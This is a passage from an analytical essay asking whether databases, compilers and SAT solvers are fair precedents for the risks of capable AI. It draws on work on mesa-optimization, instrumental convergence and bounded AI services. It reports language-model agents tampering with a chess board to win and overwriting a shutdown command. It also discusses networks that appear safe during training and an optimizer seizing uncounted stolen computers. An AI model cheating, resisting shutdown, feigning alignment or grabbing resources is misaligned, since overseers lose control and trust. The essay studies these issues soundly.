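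Demski offers several tests, and admits that none captures the distinction perfectly. The table applies them to a traditional query optimizer and to Bao.

| Test | Optimizer like System R's | Bao |
|---|---|---|
| Can it compare options before choosing? | Yes, by estimated cost | Yes, by predicted running time |
| Does trying an option have real consequences? | No, because rejected plans never run | Yes, because each trial answers a user's query |
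| Do its choices affect later ones? | Only through what a plan leaves in memory | Yes, through memory and its training data |
| Does it have to keep up with changing conditions? | It relies on someone refreshing the statistics | Yes, by retraining on recent queries |

Bao is therefore mostly a controller, with a small selection process inside each decision. Demski classifies the *multi-armed bandit*, the standard mathematical version of Bao's problem, as control for the same reason. Like a gambler choosing among slot machines, the program takes the gain or loss from every trial as well as learning from it.

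Demski also observes that a clever search contains a controller. Each option it examines uses processor time that it can't get back, so it has to choose well where to look next. This supplies part of the step that Skalse found missing in Bostrom's argument, because a program that manages its own search already controls that search. Bostrom's conclusion also requires the program to have ways to affect things outside the search and a reason to use them.

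Bao has no such reason, because it scores each plan only on the current query. *Selection vs Control* therefore suggests looking at how far ahead a program's score extends, which matters more here than whether the program learns.

### What the older programs never knew

The main reason to doubt the precedent is that solvers, planners and compilers have almost no information about the world outside their task. PostgreSQL has statistics about tables but no information about the company that owns the server or the person who might shut it down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its *affordances*, the actions open to it. The paper gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act. By this measure,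 a SAT solver has some intelligence, but it barely pursues goals and has very few affordances.

Chess allows a rough comparison with systems that have more of all three. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which language-model agents played against Stockfish, a powerful chess engine. The agents occasionally altered the board in their own favor, especially when told they could not win by normal play. Stockfish never does this, however badly it is losing, because it can only choose legal moves. In another experiment, models solving math problems sometimes overwrote a command that would have shut them down, even when told not to.

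*Lessons from a Chimp* is skeptical of much research of this kind and compares it to the search for language in apes. Telling an agent that normal play cannot win also comes close to suggesting that it cheat. The experiments show that a program with general knowledge and access to files can find moves that a chess engine could not consider, but not that the agents wanted power. Solvers provide no evidence about what such a program will do.

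The theory of power-seeking also doesn't predict that the older programs would misbehave. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that many different goals make the same intermediate aims useful, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version. In many situations, such as when a planner decides between a hash join and an index lookup, none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than another, so the claim doesn't predict which one it will choose. The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance to gain nearly absolute power.

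But rejecting the old programs as precedents doesn't show that capable AI will be dangerous. Thorstad (2026) examines informal arguments and mathematical theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and concludes that none supports a version of instrumental convergence strong enough for the usual argument about existential risk.

People may still build systems that come closer to the conditions for it. One commenter on Skalse's post gave the example of an AI asked to cure cancer, which would be more useful if it understood that a cure can be too painful, too expensive or unacceptable to the public. But the more it understands about people, the more likely it is to work out that nobody gets the cure if someone turns the AI off too early.

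### Search that nobody wrote

Engineers also wrote the older programs' objectives. Anyone can read PostgreSQL's cost formula, find a mistake and correct it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain why this may not be true of a trained neural network. (Skalse is one of the colleagues.)

Training is itself a search over a network's numerical weights, guided by an objective that engineers choose. The resulting network may be a collection of rules of thumb, or it may search through possible actions when it runs, using an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind of network a *mesa-optimizer*. Its objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training. If every door in a training maze is red, a network rewarded for reaching doors may learn to reach red things instead. In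 a maze with blue doors, it could skillfully navigate to a red object that isn't a door.

They also give a simple model of when training would favor such a network. Suppose the network will face *N* kinds of situation, each of which requires a different policy, or way of acting. Optimization effort is measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Training has *P* bits to spend, and spends *f*(*x*) of them on giving the network the ability to contribute *x* bits by searching when it runs. Each situation then receives

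(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Training must spread its remaining effort across all the situations, while the network can apply its whole search to the one it is in. Suppose *P* is 1,000, and an ability to search worth 10 bits takes 500.

| Kinds of situation | Bits for each, without learned search | Bits for each, with learned search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.5 |

In a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, rules of thumb do better than learned search on narrow tasks but worse on varied ones. This implies that databases and compilers are poor precedents for general systems partly because they are narrow.

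Neo learns to predict running times, but people wrote the procedure that uses those predictions to search for a plan. Google Maps' route finder also combines learned scores with a hand-written search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this arrangement as a possible safeguard against networks developing their own search, because doing so helps a network less when engineers have already provided one. The record of query optimizers and route finders supports their suggestion, but it is little evidence about networks that have to do all the planning themselves.

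Hubinger used the same idea to answer Skalse's criticism of Bostrom. He accepted that a problem solver won't generally rewrite itself into a system that optimizes the world. But he argued that training changes a network from outside, and could first produce a problem solver and then something more like an agent.

Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures from the "goals" of digital systems, which are narrow and depend on context. On this view, existing AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them. That describes a query optimizer well, but engineers train language models rather than writing their aims line by line. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares training with evolution. Evolution favored leaving descendants, but it gave people a separate desire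 for hot meals because that desire helped. Training could likewise produce a drive that helps a model do a task but is not a drive to do that task, though the comparison does not show how often this will happen.

### Programs that people fixed or withdrew

Engineers repair or abandon software that misbehaves, so the programs still in use look safer than all the programs anyone has tried. PostgreSQL's developers turned JIT compilation off by default, Node.js switched off a V8 compiler that caused crashes, and SATLUTION discarded its faulty solvers. A learned optimizer that took over every processor on a test server would probably never have reached a customer. Counting copies doesn't make the sample more representative, since a million servers running PostgreSQL are a million uses of one design.

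However, bug reports, accounts of outages and lists of disqualified solvers also record failures. They describe slow plans, wrong answers, security holes and endless recompilation, but not a planner or compiler acting to avoid being stopped. Survivorship bias probably hides how often such programs failed more than how they failed.

The researcher Eric Drexler treats this kind of selection as a reason for optimism. In *The Resource Frame*, he argues that evolution selected organisms that kept themselves alive, while developers select AI systems that people find useful, much as breeders selected dogs and cattle. If so, fixing and withdrawing bad systems distorts the record but also keeps the remaining systems safe, and it should work on capable AI too.

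Selection removes only the failures that people notice. A slow query is obvious, and a checker can reject a SAT solver's false proof, but a user may prefer a pleasant wrong answer to a correct one. Drexler warns of systems "very good at giving humans what they appear to want". Hubinger and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a network with the wrong objective behaves well during training because it has learned to appear safe, so selection would keep it.

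### Confining strong optimization

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also argues that stronger optimization need not make a system more dangerous. A race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, because its designers optimized it for speed. Drexler expects optimization to narrow AI services in the same way when their objectives are limited in space, time and scope, and penalize resource use and side effects. Abilities unrelated to the task would use resources without improving the result, so optimization would remove them, including any spare capacity for planning world domination.

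Bostrom's example shows how the penalty for using resources would work. Suppose an answer by the deadline is worth 100 points. The software has a 95 percent chance of finding one on its own computer, and a 99.9 percent chance if it seizes 1,000 more. Without a penalty, seizing them raises the expected score from 95 to 99.9. With a penalty of 0.01 points for each extra computer, seizing them lowers the expected score to 89.9. But if the penalty applies only to computers that the operator pays for, the software loses no points for stolen ones, and seizing them again raises the expected score to 99.9.

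Drexler's conditions are sensible, but someone has to identify the important side effects before a system can be penalized for them. Neon's outage shows how easily one can be missed, since the planner's estimate ignored the effect of a late result.

The specialized SAT solvers of 2026 are better evidence for Drexler. Green and colleagues note that most modern solvers can need exponentially long proofs for some formulas built from XOR constraints, which in their simplest form require exactly one of two variables to be true. Many of the specialized solvers don't use the traditional algorithms. As Drexler would expect, most were useless outside their own family of formulas.

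However, the agents that wrote those solvers relied on a general-purpose language model, as did the agents of Yu and colleagues. Drexler expects efficient systems to shed abilities they don't need, but reusing one broad model can take fewer resources than training a narrow one for every job.

Drexler replies that the burden of proof is uneven. Anyone who claims that all sufficiently capable AI will become dangerously autonomous has to rule out every design that stays bounded and steerable, while Drexler needs only some to exist. Solvers and planners make it more plausible that such designs exist. They don't show that companies will choose such designs under the pressure Branwen predicted, when a more general agent is cheaper to build or more useful.
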